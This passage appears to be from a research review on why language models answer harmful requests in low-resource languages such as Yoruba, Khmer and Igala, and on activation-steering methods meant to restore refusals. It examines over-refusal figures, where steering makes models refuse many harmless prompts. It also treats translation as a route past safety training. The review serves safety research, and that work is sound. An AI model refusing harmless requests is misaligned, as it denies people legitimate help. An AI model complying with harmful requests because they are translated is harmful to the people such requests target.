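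The lists might hardly overlap simply because the use of experts in the last layer has little to do with harm in some of these languages. The top ten experts in each list would then be there mostly by chance. Kompella and Mahajan also did not test whether routing Indian-language prompts through the English experts restores refusals. Bandarkar and colleagues tried a similar change in three other models, for mathematical and medical questions. In the middle layers, promoting experts used in English improved results by 1% to 2%, but interventions in other layers made them worse. Forcing languages to share experts in the last layer may therefore work poorly even if the mechanism is real.

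### Why one push fades and repeated pushes work

If the model refused whenever the harmfulness signal was high enough, a push along the harmfulness direction should produce a refusal at once. Kompella and Mahajan added the direction at layer 10 for a single pass through the network. They then converted the activations at later layers directly into words and recorded the log-probability of a refusal word, where higher numbers mean that the word is likelier:

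| Layer | Without the push | With the push | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | −6.05 | −4.35 | +1.70 |
| 12 | −10.60 | −8.98 | +1.62 |
| 14 | −17.51 | −16.89 | +0.62 |
| 18 (output) | −38.39 | −39.70 | −1.31 |

At layer 10, the push made a refusal word about 5.5 times as likely. Most of this effect had disappeared by layer 14, and none of it reached the output. The late layers make much larger changes in a nearly perpendicular direction, which a single push evidently does not control. Pushing at several layers made the effect last only one or two layers longer.

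Repeating the push at every token the model generated was far more effective. The model refused 65% of the harmful Indian-language prompts it had previously answered, and only 4% of harmless prompts. A push of the same size in a random direction restored about 13% of refusals, so most of the effect was specific to the harmfulness direction.

A repeated push can work where a single one fails because a model writes one token at a time, and each token becomes part of the input for the next. During Sarvam-30B's written reasoning, a push that slightly raises the chance of a remark about harm has many opportunities to produce one, and that remark then influences everything the model writes afterwards.

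Suppose that the reasoning has 50 steps, each with a 0.2% chance of mentioning harm, and that the model refuses if any step does. A push raises the chance to 3% for the step it affects. These figures are invented:

| Steps pushed | Chance of refusal |
|---|---|
| None | 10% |
| One | 12% |
| All 50 | 78% |

*Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi, 2025) provides independent evidence that a model's written reasoning influences whether it refuses, and does not simply report a decision already made. In four open reasoning models, holding the reasoning fixed greatly reduced the variation in whether a model refused the same request.

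The success rate in Sarvam-30B is uncertain. The 95% confidence intervals run from 50% to 78% for harmful prompts and from 1% to 13% for harmless ones, which implies only about 40 harmful and 50 harmless prompts. In a separate comparison of layers, repeated pushes restored 93% of refusals at layer 8, 80% at layer 10 and 29% at layer 14. Kompella and Mahajan infer that the model commits to refusing or complying at around layers 11 to 12. They do not report how often the model refused harmless prompts at each of these layers, so layer 8 may not be the best place to intervene.

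They also steered along the direction that separates refusing replies from complying ones, which restored at most one refusal in five attempts. That direction may therefore mostly result from a refusal already under way. If so, its being at right angles to the harmfulness direction would be weaker evidence about what determines whether the model refuses.

The repeated push worked, which is good evidence that Sarvam-30B can refuse in these languages without retraining. It is weaker evidence that the model had already recognised the harm adequately, because strengthening the harmfulness signal would help whether the signal was too faint or the signal was clear and the later step unreliable.

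### The cost of other ways to raise refusals

Kompella and Mahajan also tried to raise refusals by changing the late layers directly. They estimated how much each component contributes to a refusal and found that, in the last layer, the experts strongly promote refusal and attention opposes it almost as strongly. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) reports that in other reasoning models, a small fraction of attention heads, the parallel units that make up attention, similarly lower the refusal signal on harmful prompts.

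The next table gives the results of several edits. The cost is perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, relative to the unedited model:

| Edit | Previously answered harmful prompts now refused | Perplexity (unedited = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Reduce last-layer attention to a half | 54% | 1.09 |
| Reduce last-layer attention to a quarter | 37% | 1.92 |
| Double the output of the last layer's experts | 50% | 2.16 |
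| Triple the output of the last layer's shared expert | 0% | 23.7 |
| Edit selected attention heads | 0% to 3% | 0.94 to 1.01 |

Halving attention was the best of these edits. It had few side effects and caused the model to refuse only one of 35 harmless prompts. Reducing attention further restored fewer refusals and had worse side effects. The figure for doubling the experts' output comes from six prompts, and the model produced degraded text instead of clean refusals. Tripling the shared expert's output destroyed the model's fluency. Editing selected heads did no better than leaving the model alone, though many of those replies reached the length limit before the model had committed to an answer.

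The comparison is rough because Kompella and Mahajan tested the edits on different sets of prompts. They did not measure perplexity for the repeated push, so how much it degrades the model's writing is unknown. For the other edits, they measured perplexity on WikiText-2, a collection of English Wikipedia articles, so the results are little guide to how well the edited model still writes Hindi or Tamil.

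Much of the organisation recurred in Qwen3-30B-A3B, an unrelated mixture-of-experts model. It complied with 28% of harmful prompts in the Indian languages and 7% in English. Its late experts promoted refusal while attention opposed it. The overlap between different languages' experts again peaked in the middle layers and fell to chance by the last layer. Weakening attention barely affected perplexity here either. But strengthening the experts raised the refusal rate by at most 24 percentage points, to 59%, and strengthening them further broke the model's output.

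Kompella and Mahajan used a version of Qwen3 that does not write out its reasoning, so they could not test in that model whether refusal builds up during a reply. Their evidence that it does comes only from Sarvam-30B, and most of it from 100 prompts paired with their translations.

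## What evidence decides between the two explanations

Both explanations predict that a model will answer harmful requests in Khmer or Yoruba, but they differ on how harmful and harmless prompts score along the refusal direction. If the model detects harm but does not refuse, harmful prompts score clearly higher than harmless ones but still too low to trigger refusal. If the model fails to separate the two kinds of prompt, their scores overlap.

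### A threshold model

Assume that a model refuses a prompt whenever its score exceeds a threshold τ. Let τ be 6, and let the harmful and the harmless scores each follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Then:

share refused = Φ(mean − τ)

AUC = Φ((harmful mean − harmless mean) / √2)

Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. The √2 is there because the difference between two independent scores varies more than either score does. Here are two invented cases, with the figure for harmful prompts first:

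| | Shifted case | Overlapping case |
|---|---|---|
| Mean scores | 5 and 0 | 3 and 2 |
| AUC | above 0.99 | 0.76 |
| Refused without steering | 16% and 0% | 0.1% and 0% |
| Refused after adding 3 | 98% and 0.1% | 50% and 16% |
| Refused after adding 5 | 100% and 16% | 98% and 84% |

Adding 3 almost completely fixes the shifted case. In the overlapping case, the same addition gets the model to refuse only half of the harmful prompts. Adding enough to raise that to 98% makes it refuse most harmless prompts too.

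Refusal rates alone may not tell a developer which case applies. Suppose the shifted language sat two points lower, with means of 3 for harmful prompts and −2 for harmless ones. In both cases, the model would then refuse 0.1% of harmful prompts and practically no harmless ones. Adding 5 would still raise refusals of harmful prompts to 98% in both cases, but the model would also refuse 84% of harmless prompts in the other case, compared with 0.1% in the shifted case.

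Refusal rates further from zero are more informative, because we can use them with the threshold model to estimate how well a language model separates harmful from harmless prompts. Aziz and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B refused 57.0% of harmful prompts in Japanese and 0.6% of harmless ones. Under the threshold model, the average harmful prompt lies 0.2 standard deviations above the threshold and the average harmless one 2.5 below it, which implies an AUC of 0.97. Llama's weakness in Japanese therefore looks like the shifted case.

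The same calculation fails for Qwen2.5-7B in Amharic, where the model refused 4.4% of harmful prompts and 5.4% of harmless ones. Those rates imply an AUC of about 0.5, but the AUC measured from activations was well above that in every language. Even with an AUC of 0.75, a model that refused 4.4% of harmful prompts should have refused only about 0.4% of harmless ones. Something other than the harm score must cause many of Qwen's refusals in Amharic.

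A uniform downward shift does not fit the averages either, because it would make the models refuse fewer harmless prompts. Across the three models, the average refusal rate for harmless prompts rose from about 1% in high-resource languages to 9.8% in low-resource ones. Either the scores for harmful and harmless prompts also move closer together, or the models refuse some harmless prompts for unrelated reasons, such as failing to understand them.

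The threshold model can explain one puzzling result. When Ivanova added the English direction, it nearly eliminated compliance in Belarusian but only halved it in Bashkir and Tajik. Yet it moved harmful prompts by similar amounts in all three languages, about 1.6 standard deviations in Belarusian, 1.4 in Bashkir and 1.6 in Tajik. On this model, compliance fell less in Bashkir and Tajik because harmful prompts in those languages started much further below the threshold.

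### Sorting failures by where they arise

*Minionese*, published in July 2026, tries to locate the failures inside the model. It divides its 18 languages into four groups by how much training data they have:

- English, Spanish, Chinese, German and French
- Arabic, Russian, Korean and Japanese
- Turkish, Indonesian, Hindi and Swahili
- Yoruba, Zulu, Scottish Gaelic, Guaraní and Javanese

On plainly translated prompts in the last group, the average compliance rate was nearly 80% for Llama-3.1-8B, about 55% for Qwen2.5-7B and about 35% for Aya-Expanse-8B.

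The study distinguishes three kinds of failure. In an upstream failure, the harm signal is too weak to trigger refusal. In a downstream failure, the model represents the harm but something suppresses the refusal signal. In a mixed failure, both signals are weak. A refusal signal counts as weak if the activation scores 0.95 or less along a refusal direction computed from English.

In all three models, most failures were mixed. A few were upstream, all in the group with the least data, and none were downstream. The paper gives no percentages, and it classifies each language at each layer instead of each prompt, so we cannot say what share of the answered prompts failed in each way.

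The lack of downstream failures does not rule out the view that models recognise harm without acting on it. Even if nothing suppresses refusal, the harm signal could be detectable but too weak to trigger one, a case *Minionese* classifies as mixed. The study's interpretation of languages such as Turkish and Hindi is close to this view.

The signal is weaker outside English. The average gap between harmful and harmless prompts along the main refusal direction fell from 9.7 in English to 5.3 in other languages for Qwen, from 6.1 to 3.8 for Aya, and from 2.8 to 0.75 for Llama. The cutoff of 0.95 is about a tenth of the English gap in Qwen but about a third of it in Llama, so it probably does not mean the same thing in both models.

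Another result fits neither explanation well. If refusals were weak mainly because the harm signal was weak, languages with a stronger harm signal should also have a stronger refusal signal. This was true in Qwen, with a correlation of 0.53 across languages, but in Llama and Aya the correlation was strongly negative (−0.68 and −0.79). *Minionese* includes no steering experiments, so it cannot show whether strengthening either signal would restore refusals.

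### When a better readout would help

Suppose a request gets a high harm score in English but a low one in translation. Ahnouch and Elaachak (2026), in *Semantic Fibers and Cross-Gram Interference*, ask whether a developer could fix this by measuring harm along a different direction, without changing the model's activations. They distinguish three situations, which a toy example can illustrate. In the example, each activation is a pair of numbers, harm always moves the activation along (1, 0), and the developer starts by using the first number as the score.

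In the first situation, the problem is the readout. If translation moves activations along (0.6, 0.8), each unit of movement changes the score by 0.6. The developer can switch to the direction (1, −0.75). The new score still registers harm at full strength, but translation no longer affects it, because 0.6 − 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.

In the second case, a fix exists but is too unstable to use. If translation moves activations along (0.995, 0.1), nearly the same direction as harm, the direction that cancels it is (1, −9.95). Scoring along that direction multiplies any random error in an activation's second coordinate by about ten.

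In the third case, translation moves activations along (1, 0), the same direction as harm. Every direction that is sensitive to harm is then also sensitive to the change of language, so no new readout can separate them.

Ahnouch and Elaachak built synthetic versions of all three situations in which the original readout gave identical scores, so the scores alone could not distinguish them. The best practical replacement reduced the change in score between languages by 71% in the first situation, 13% in the second and not at all in the third. In the second, the exact fix also cut accuracy to 52%, barely better than guessing.

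The framework has not yet been tried on refusal in a chat model. Its only test on a real model used 300 harmless, professionally translated sentences and a multilingual sentence encoder, which turns sentences into vectors and does not chat or refuse. The encoder was in the second situation. The exact fix made the change in score between languages 47% larger, while a more cautious fix reduced it by 7% in the languages used to design the fix and by 13% in three others.

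Harm and language can also collide even when harmful and harmless prompts do not overlap. Ahnouch and Elaachak look for one direction and one threshold that work in every language. If translation into Khmer lowers every prompt's score by 3, harm and language collide by their definition. But a developer who knows that a prompt is in Khmer can lower the threshold by 3, or add 3 to the score. This correction fails only if the shift varies unpredictably from prompt to prompt.

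### How the measurements can mislead

A high AUC is the main evidence for the shifted case, but differences in topic and phrasing between PolyRefuse's harmful and harmless prompts may inflate it and make an overlapping case look shifted. For example, if harmful prompts average 5, everyday harmless prompts average 0, and harmless prompts phrased like the harmful ones average 4, the AUC would be above 0.99 against the everyday prompts but 0.76 against the similarly phrased ones. Adding 3 would make the model refuse 84% of the similarly phrased harmless prompts.

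A classifier that appears to detect harm from a model's activations may be responding to alarming words instead. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang and colleagues showed that classifiers that only count words told similar collections of harmful and harmless prompts apart with 84% to 100% accuracy, nearly as well as classifiers that read a model's activations. The activation classifiers also labelled 40% to 80% of a set of harmless prompts as harmful because they contained alarming words, such as "kill" in a question about how to kill a computer process.

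However, activations contain information beyond vocabulary. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) used English prompts whose safe and unsafe versions share the same alarming words. Classifiers using activations had an AUC 0.15 to 0.20 higher than one using only the text. On a second set of prompts, the advantage ranged from 0.03 to 0.20, and the activation classifiers wrongly flagged 29% to 42% of requests that sounded harmful but were not. Their output therefore depends on both whether a request is harmful and whether it sounds harmful.

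Even the matched pairs in *Minionese* differ somewhat in vocabulary, since a harmful prompt about inciting violence becomes a harmless one about encouraging peace. A stricter test in languages such as Yoruba and Khmer would use the same alarming words in both prompts, as Tsatsos's test did.

Bad translation distorts the results in the other direction. If a fifth of the harmful prompts lose their harmful meaning in translation and score like harmless ones, a model that separates the rest perfectly has an AUC of only 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9. No steering method should make the model refuse these mistranslated prompts. Automatic checks of translation quality are a weak safeguard. For Yoruba, Aziz and colleagues measured a similarity of 91.8 out of 100 between the English prompts and their back-translations, whereas the team that built PolyRefuse had measured 72.4.

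Aziz and colleagues partly addressed this with IndoSafety, a collection of harmful prompts written or edited by native speakers of Indonesian, Javanese, Sundanese and Minangkabau. The three models refused only 6% to 16% of the prompts, but classifiers applied to their activations missed only about 5%. Translation errors can hardly explain this gap between recognition and refusal. However, some of the prompts concern milder risks, such as relying too much on a chatbot, and a model may handle these well without refusing.

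The replies can also mislead. *LSR* (2026), a benchmark for West African languages, notes that a model may refuse less in a language simply because it writes that language less coherently. To address this, it uses prompts written by native speakers, which improves the input but does not stop the model from writing incoherent replies. *Minionese* excluded incoherent replies and found almost none, but its filter checked only language, characters and length, so a fluent but off-topic reply would pass.

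Oppong and colleagues had native speakers read the replies and found both kinds of failure. One model answered Twi prompts by copying them or inserting Bible verses. Mistral-7B gave a coherent Swahili answer that complied with a harmful request, so it evidently understood the request but failed to refuse it.

Automatic labels add further error. In *AfriGuard* (2026), an existing multilingual refusal detector scored below 70 out of 100 on F1 (which penalises both missed refusals and false alarms), while a detector trained on African languages scored above 90. AUCs computed from activations avoid this error because they do not depend on the replies.

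The choice of layer also matters. Aziz and colleagues read each model at the layer where removing the direction reduced refusals most in high-resource languages, which was layer 15 in Qwen, 20 in Gemma and 10 in Llama. If a language's harm signal peaks at a different layer, as Ivanova suspects for Bashkir and Tajik, its prompts may seem to overlap at the chosen one. Researchers can avoid this by using one set of prompts to choose a layer for each language. They can then test that layer on another set, to avoid favouring one that did well only by chance.

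### Which explanation fits where

In languages with plenty of data, the evidence best fits the shifted case. Llama refused only about half of the harmful prompts in Japanese and Korean but almost no harmless ones, so it clearly distinguishes the two. The matched pairs in *Minionese* support a similar conclusion for Turkish and Hindi, although the signal in those languages is weaker as well as lower.

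For low-resource languages, the clearest evidence comes from the harmful prompts that the model still did not refuse when Aziz and colleagues applied steering to every prompt their classifier labelled harmful. The table shows the percentage of these failures in which the classifier had missed the harm, so they did not steer the prompt. In the rest, the classifier had detected the harm, but steering did not produce a refusal.

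| Language | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swahili | 29 | 58 | 61 |
| Amharic | 23 | 100 | 54 |
| Khmer | 63 | 100 | 53 |
| Sinhala | 33 | 95 | 40 |
| Yoruba | 38 | 100 | 26 |

Gemma fits the shifted case well. The classifier missed only 9.4% of all harmful prompts, and steering almost always worked on the rest. Poor separation can explain most of the few remaining failures.

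In Llama, the classifier missed 32.2% of harmful prompts even after the team adjusted it with 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples in each language. That suggests considerable overlap between harmful and harmless prompts, though a better classifier might miss fewer. Llama also often failed to refuse prompts that the classifier caught, so both explanations seem to apply.

Qwen's results vary by language. In Burmese, the classifier had missed the harm in 89% of the remaining failures, which points to overlap. In Swahili, Amharic and Sinhala, it usually detected the harm, but steering still failed. Neither case of the threshold model predicts this failure, so either the steering was too weak or refusal in these languages depends only weakly on the harm score.

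Yoruba is the most disputed language. Aziz and colleagues could distinguish harmful from harmless Yoruba prompts far better than chance, but the classifiers in *Minionese* came close to chance in the late layers. Aziz and colleagues used earlier layers, so either the layer or the prompts could explain the difference. For Zulu and Guaraní, the evidence favours overlap but comes only from *Minionese*.

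One experiment could decide between the two explanations in most of these cases. Native speakers would write pairs of harmful and harmless prompts in Yoruba, Amharic, Swahili and Burmese, using the same alarming words in both. Researchers would measure how well the refusal direction separates the harmful prompts from the harmless ones (the AUC), at a layer chosen with separate prompts. They would then steer the model on every prompt with increasing strength, and human readers would sort the replies into refusals, answers and nonsense.

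In the threshold model, adding λ to every score has the same effect as lowering τ by λ. If we plot the refusal rate on harmful prompts against the rate on harmless prompts as λ increases, the area under this steering curve should therefore equal the AUC of the scores. If both are high, the scores were only shifted, and steering can repair the failure. If both are low, the scores of harmful and harmless prompts overlap, and the model needs a better representation of harm. If the AUC of the scores is high but the area under the steering curve is low, the model represents the harm but refusal does not follow the score, and steering harder along the same direction will not help.

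## Steering non-English prompts toward refusal

If harmful prompts score higher than harmless ones but too low to trigger refusal, steering can in principle make the model refuse them. A developer still has to decide which prompts to steer and how far. Researchers have tried adding a fixed amount to every prompt's score, raising only scores below a set minimum, and steering only prompts that a classifier labels harmful. These methods differ most in how they affect harmless prompts.

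### What each design does to a score

In the formulas below, v is the steering direction scaled to length 1, so a prompt's score is s = h · v.

| Design | Change to the activation | New score |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed push | h' = h + λv | s + λ |
| Floor | h' = h + max(0, α − h · v) v | s or α, whichever is larger |
| Conditional push | h' = h + λv if the classifier's output exceeds a cut-off t | s + λ for those prompts only |

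Conditional methods also differ in how they treat prompts that score below the cut-off. CAST, an earlier method, does not steer them. Aziz and colleagues remove the part of the activation along v, which sets the score to 0 and makes refusal less likely.

In this invented example, a model refuses any prompt that scores above 5. The conditional method is the version that also removes the direction, and its classifier misses the second harmful prompt:

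| Prompt | Original score | Fixed push of 3 | Floor of 6 | Conditional push of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 4 | 7 | 6 | 7 |
| Harmful | 3 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Harmless | 2.5 | 5.5 | 6 | 0 |
| Harmless | −1 | 2 | 6 | 0 |

With the fixed push, the model refuses both harmful prompts and one of the two harmless ones. With the floor, it refuses all four. With the conditional push, it refuses neither harmless prompt but still answers one of the harmful ones.

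Adding a fixed amount to every prompt's score preserves the differences between scores, while a floor raises all prompts below it to the same score. The floor also changes the lowest scores the most, and these usually belong to harmless prompts. If refusal depended only on the score, no floor could be selective, because a floor above the refusal threshold would make the model refuse everything and a lower one would not change which prompts it refuses. In a real model, harmful and harmless prompts still differ in the rest of their activations. Later layers can use those differences, but experiments are needed to show whether they do.

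### A fixed push for every prompt

Wang et al. and Ivanova both steered models toward refusal by a fixed amount. The models then refused almost all harmful prompts in most languages, but in Yoruba, Bashkir and Tajik they refused only about half of the harmful prompts they had answered before steering.

Aziz and colleagues also steered the models on every prompt in IndoSafety, which native speakers of Indonesian and related languages wrote or edited. Steering raised the share of prompts refused from 6.0% to 71.5% for Qwen2.5-7B, from 14.9% to 92.7% for Gemma-2-9B and from 16.2% to 62.4% for Llama-3.1-8B. Machine translation therefore can't explain why steering works, at least in these languages.

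None of these experiments steered harmless prompts toward refusal, so they do not measure how much over-refusal steering causes. Repeated steering in Sarvam-30B caused little over-refusal, but the sample was small.

Choosing the steering strength λ is also difficult, because low-resource languages need stronger steering than high-resource ones. A single value may therefore be too weak for Khmer or stronger than English needs. A developer could set λ separately for each language, but the system would then have to identify the language of every prompt, including prompts that mix two.

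Increasing the strength of a steering vector can change which behaviour it produces. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) trained a single vector that steers a model toward four different tasks at four different strengths. Hewitt trained the vector to do this, and a difference-in-means vector may behave more simply. But the result is a good reason to test a model's replies at the strength a developer intends to use, instead of extrapolating from a lower one.

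### Raising scores to a floor

In *Latent Space Refusal Anchoring for Low-Resource African Languages*, Faruna (2026) applied the floor design to Llama-3-8B, Llama-3.1-70B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B. The method, LSR-Anchoring, needs no data in the target language. Faruna computed the refusal direction from 100 harmful and 50 harmless English prompts, then tested it in Yoruba, Igbo, Hausa, Igala (which has over two million speakers in Nigeria), Swahili and Arabic. The tests used 90 harmful prompts in Igala and 100 in each of the other languages, plus 50 harmless prompts.

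The best trade-off was on Mistral-7B in Igala, where refusals of harmful prompts rose by 75 percentage points and the model refused 6% of harmless ones. That 6% is three prompts out of 50, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 16%. In Yoruba, the same model's refusals of harmful prompts rose by 25 points, and it refused 8% of harmless ones.

The results for Qwen2.5-7B show how much the outcome depends on the language. These are the refusal rates in per cent at the highest floor that Faruna tried:

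| Language | Harmful, before | Harmful, after | Harmless, after | Selectivity, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Igbo | 22 | 60 | 10 | 50 |
| Igala | 2 | 51 | 6 | 45 |
| Yoruba | 1 | 36 | 24 | 12 |
| Hausa | 4 | 55 | 50 | 5 |
| Swahili | 2 | 13 | 12 | 1 |
| Arabic | 11 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The paper's abstract reports harm to harmless prompts below 8% on Mistral and Qwen. At this floor, that holds for Qwen only in Igala and Arabic, and in Arabic the model refused almost no prompts, harmful or harmless. Lower floors did not solve the problem in Hausa, where selectivity never exceeded 14 points. Faruna tested four increasing floors, and refusals of harmful Hausa prompts rose from 14% to 26%, 45% and 55%, while refusals of harmless ones rose from 2% to 12%, 34% and 50%.

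Oppong and colleagues had found that harmful and harmless prompts in Hausa and Swahili barely differ along the English refusal direction in Qwen2.5-7B. Steering along such a direction should raise refusals of both about equally, as it did here. The results for Igbo and Igala are harder to explain this way. If they are sound, the model must have used other differences between harmful and harmless prompts that the floor did not remove.

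### The collapse on Llama-3-8B

On Llama-3-8B, the floor made the model refuse nearly everything. Refusals of harmful Igala prompts rose by 81 points, but the model also refused all 50 harmless ones. In the other five languages, it refused between 96% and 100% of harmless prompts. The threshold model predicts this for any floor above the refusal threshold. The Igala result came from the lowest floor in the sweep, so an even lower one might have led to fewer refusals of harmless prompts.

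Some of the published gains for this model cannot be right, because adding them to the refusal rates Faruna gives for the unsteered model produces totals above 100% in four of the six languages, including 110% in Igbo.

Faruna then replaced the difference in means with a direction from a sparse autoencoder, a separately trained network that breaks activations down into many features, only a few of which are active for any one text. Faruna chose a feature that was active on harmful English prompts and inactive on harmless ones. Steering with this direction raised refusals of harmful prompts by 70 points in Igbo, 62 in Igala, 53 in Hausa, 20 in Swahili and 6 in Yoruba.

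Faruna says that this version eliminates the collapse, but never counted how many harmless prompts the model refused with it. The claim is based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much steering changes the probabilities of the next token and is zero if nothing changes. Faruna argues that a value below 1 rules out a collapse, but the values for Igbo (2.35) and Igala (1.35) are above 1. A value below 1 also doesn't guarantee that the model will answer harmless prompts, since Qwen refused half of the harmless Hausa prompts at a divergence of only 0.49.

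The paper's strongest results are on Llama-3.1-70B, where steering raised refusals of harmful prompts by 100 points in Yoruba and Igala, 99 in Igbo and 96 in Hausa. Faruna did not measure refusals of harmless prompts on this model either, and a model that refused every request in these languages would have the same gains. The divergence was 3.53 in Yoruba and 2.58 in Igala, both above the paper's limit of 2.5.

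### Are the refusals real?

Faruna read 128 of the replies to check whether those counted as refusals were genuine. On the 70-billion-parameter model, 92% were genuine in Yoruba and 84% in Igala. On the smaller models, most expressed uncertainty about the language rather than declining because the request was harmful. Faruna therefore treats the gains on small models as upper bounds, including the 75-point gain for Mistral in Igala. One person labelled all 128 replies, so it is unknown how closely another reader would have agreed.

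Confusion about the language does not fully explain the Mistral result. If the model had merely failed to understand Igala, it should have given the same reply to harmless Igala prompts, but it turned away only three of 50. Something about the harmful prompts seems to have triggered the reply, even though the reply did not mention harm. The outcome may be acceptable for Igala users either way, since the model gives no harmful help, but it is weak evidence that steering restored the model's English refusal behaviour.

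The refusal rates before steering are also hard to reconcile with other work. Faruna found that Qwen2.5-7B refused 11% of harmful prompts in Arabic and 2% in Swahili, while Aziz and colleagues measured 82.5% and 22.9%. Different prompts could explain part of this, but are unlikely to explain a gap of more than 70 points in Arabic. The method of counting refusals might explain more. Faruna's earlier benchmark, *LSR*, searched replies for English phrases such as "I cannot" and also counted very short replies as likely refusals. The later paper does not describe its automatic method, but a similar search would miss most refusals written in Arabic.

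Two other choices probably make the results look better than they are. Faruna reports the best floor for each model and language, apparently chosen using the same prompts that produced the reported results. The tests of general ability also used lower floors than those that restored refusals. On Mistral, a floor of 2 lowered the score on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, by about one percentage point, but the Igala result needed a floor of 25. On Qwen, MMLU was tested only at floors up to 40, while the refusal results in the table used a floor of 70.

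### Why Arabic got worse

In Arabic, steering toward refusal appears to have made models less safe. Qwen's refusal rate on harmful prompts fell from 11% to 1%, and Llama-3.1-70B's fell by 20 percentage points. With the sparse-autoencoder direction, Llama-3-8B's rate fell from 90% to 42%, and to about 7% at a higher floor.

Faruna concludes that Arabic safety representations occupy a different region of activation space, so a direction taken from English points the wrong way. Wang and colleagues' experiments count against this, because removing the English direction also eliminated most Arabic refusals in every model they tested. That should not happen if Arabic refusals depended on something unrelated.

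Other explanations are at least as plausible. The floor may have changed the language or wording of the replies, so that an automatic count missed refusals it had previously caught. A high floor may also have garbled the output, especially since Faruna generated every reply with a strong penalty on repeated tokens. Reading the Arabic replies would distinguish these possibilities. Faruna also writes that Arabic fails on every model and at every strength, but the paper reports a gain of 21 points on Llama-3-8B with the difference in means, one of the four impossible totals.

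Faruna advises against using the method in Arabic without computing a direction from Arabic prompts. This is sensible whatever the cause, because a developer who deployed it in Arabic because of the Igala results could weaken a safeguard that had been working.

### Predicting where a floor will work

Faruna suggests that steering works in languages where a model already refuses between 10% and 65% of harmful prompts. But Qwen initially refused only 2% of harmful prompts in Igala and 4% in Hausa, and steering raised both rates by about 50 points. A low starting rate leaves more room for improvement, so there was little reason to expect a lower limit. Steering also made Qwen worse in Arabic, where its starting rate of 11% was inside the suggested range.

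The paper also measures how far a language lies from English with a quantity called Refusal Centroid Drift:

drift = 1 − cos(mean activation on harmful English prompts, mean activation on harmful prompts in the language)

In *LSR*, the same name stands for something else:

drift = 1 − (refusal rate in the language) / (refusal rate in English)

That version came from Gemini 2.5 Flash's replies to 14 prompts per language, without access to activations. Both papers report 0.55 for Igala, but the match is a coincidence. Yoruba had the lowest drift of the four West African languages in the benchmark, at 0.35, but has the highest in the later paper, at 0.95.

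Another weakness of the newer measure is that it compares whole average activations instead of the differences between harmful and harmless prompts, so the part of the activation specific to the language does not cancel out. Two languages could therefore have the same refusal direction and still show a large drift.

### Steering only prompts judged harmful

A conditional push avoids the floor's main problem, because a harmless prompt stays clear of the push as long as the classifier labels it correctly. Aziz and colleagues build their classifier from the ten high-resource languages in their set:

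1. They compute a harmfulness direction for each language, from its harmful and harmless training prompts.
2. They find ten axes that together span these directions. A prompt's positions along the axes give ten numbers, z₁ to z₁₀, which replace the thousands in the full activation. This is the rank-10 subspace.
3. They fit a logistic regression, which combines the ten numbers into one output, g = w₁z₁ + … + w₁₀z₁₀ + c. The training data are 200 harmful and 200 harmless prompts from each high-resource language, plus 32 of each kind from the target language.
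4. They use labelled examples to choose the cut-off t, and treat a prompt as harmful if g exceeds it.

The target-language examples mainly help by adjusting the cut-off, since scores shift between languages. Using ten axes instead of one also helps, but less. In a version that used only high-resource languages to find the axes, the average F1 score rose from 0.776 with one axis to 0.810 with ten.

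Aziz and colleagues then set the strength of the push from the high-resource scores:

λ = (upper quartile of harmful scores) − (lower quartile of harmless scores)

Suppose the upper quartile of the harmful scores is 8 and the lower quartile of the harmless ones is 1, so λ is 7. Three quarters of harmless prompts score above 1, and adding 7 would raise them above 8, higher than three quarters of the harmful prompts in languages where the models refuse reliably. Steering every prompt this strongly would probably make the model refuse most harmless requests, so the method relies on its classifier to pick out the harmful ones.

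The method uses the same steering strength for every target language, so the developer does not have to tune it for each one. It also requires no change to the model's weights.

### Results in six low-resource languages

This table gives averages over Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B in Swahili, Amharic, Burmese, Khmer, Sinhala and Yoruba. Refusal rates are in per cent:

| Method | Harmful refused | Harmless refused | Selectivity |
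|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 43.9 | 9.9 | 34.0 |
| Aziz and colleagues, high-resource data only | 54.5 | 10.1 | 44.4 |
| Aziz and colleagues, with target-language examples | 67.2 | 12.7 | 54.5 |
| CAST, with the same data | 51.9 | 18.3 | 33.6 |
| AdaSteer, with the same data | 59.6 | 52.8 | 6.8 |

With target-language examples, the method raised selectivity over the unsteered model in all 18 combinations of model and language. Average selectivity rose from 15.3 to 42.4 for Qwen, from 60.1 to 79.6 for Gemma and from 26.6 to 41.5 for Llama. The refusal rate for harmful prompts was still well below the 87.9% that the same models reach in high-resource languages without steering.

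Results were poor in some languages, which the averages don't show. Qwen's refusals of harmful Amharic prompts rose from 4.4% to 32.2%, so it still answered about two thirds of them. In Yoruba, Qwen refused 87.2% of harmful prompts but also 48.6% of harmless ones, up from 39.8%. In Sinhala, its refusals of harmless prompts rose from 11.6% to 25.6%.

Gemma's results in Yoruba show the benefit of removing the direction from prompts that the classifier labels harmless. Its refusals of harmful prompts rose from 66.6% to 90.4%, while refusals of harmless ones fell from 30.4% to 25.6%. A fixed push or a floor would not be expected to reduce refusals of harmless prompts, since both can only raise a prompt's score.

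### CAST and AdaSteer

The two methods that Aziz and colleagues used for comparison also adapt to the prompt. Conditional Activation Steering (CAST) compares the activation with a condition vector and steers if their cosine similarity crosses a threshold. AdaSteer uses both a refusal direction and a harmfulness direction, and calculates how far to push along them for each prompt.

On average, neither CAST nor AdaSteer was more selective than no steering. CAST had little effect on Qwen and Gemma, and on Llama it increased refusals of both harmful and harmless prompts. AdaSteer made the models refuse more than half of all harmless prompts.

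AdaSteer's figure of 6.8 somewhat understates its performance, because Aziz and colleagues re-estimated its directions from their own data. With the released vectors, AdaSteer's mean selectivity was about 29. CAST's was about 31 with its released data. Both are still below the unsteered models' 34.

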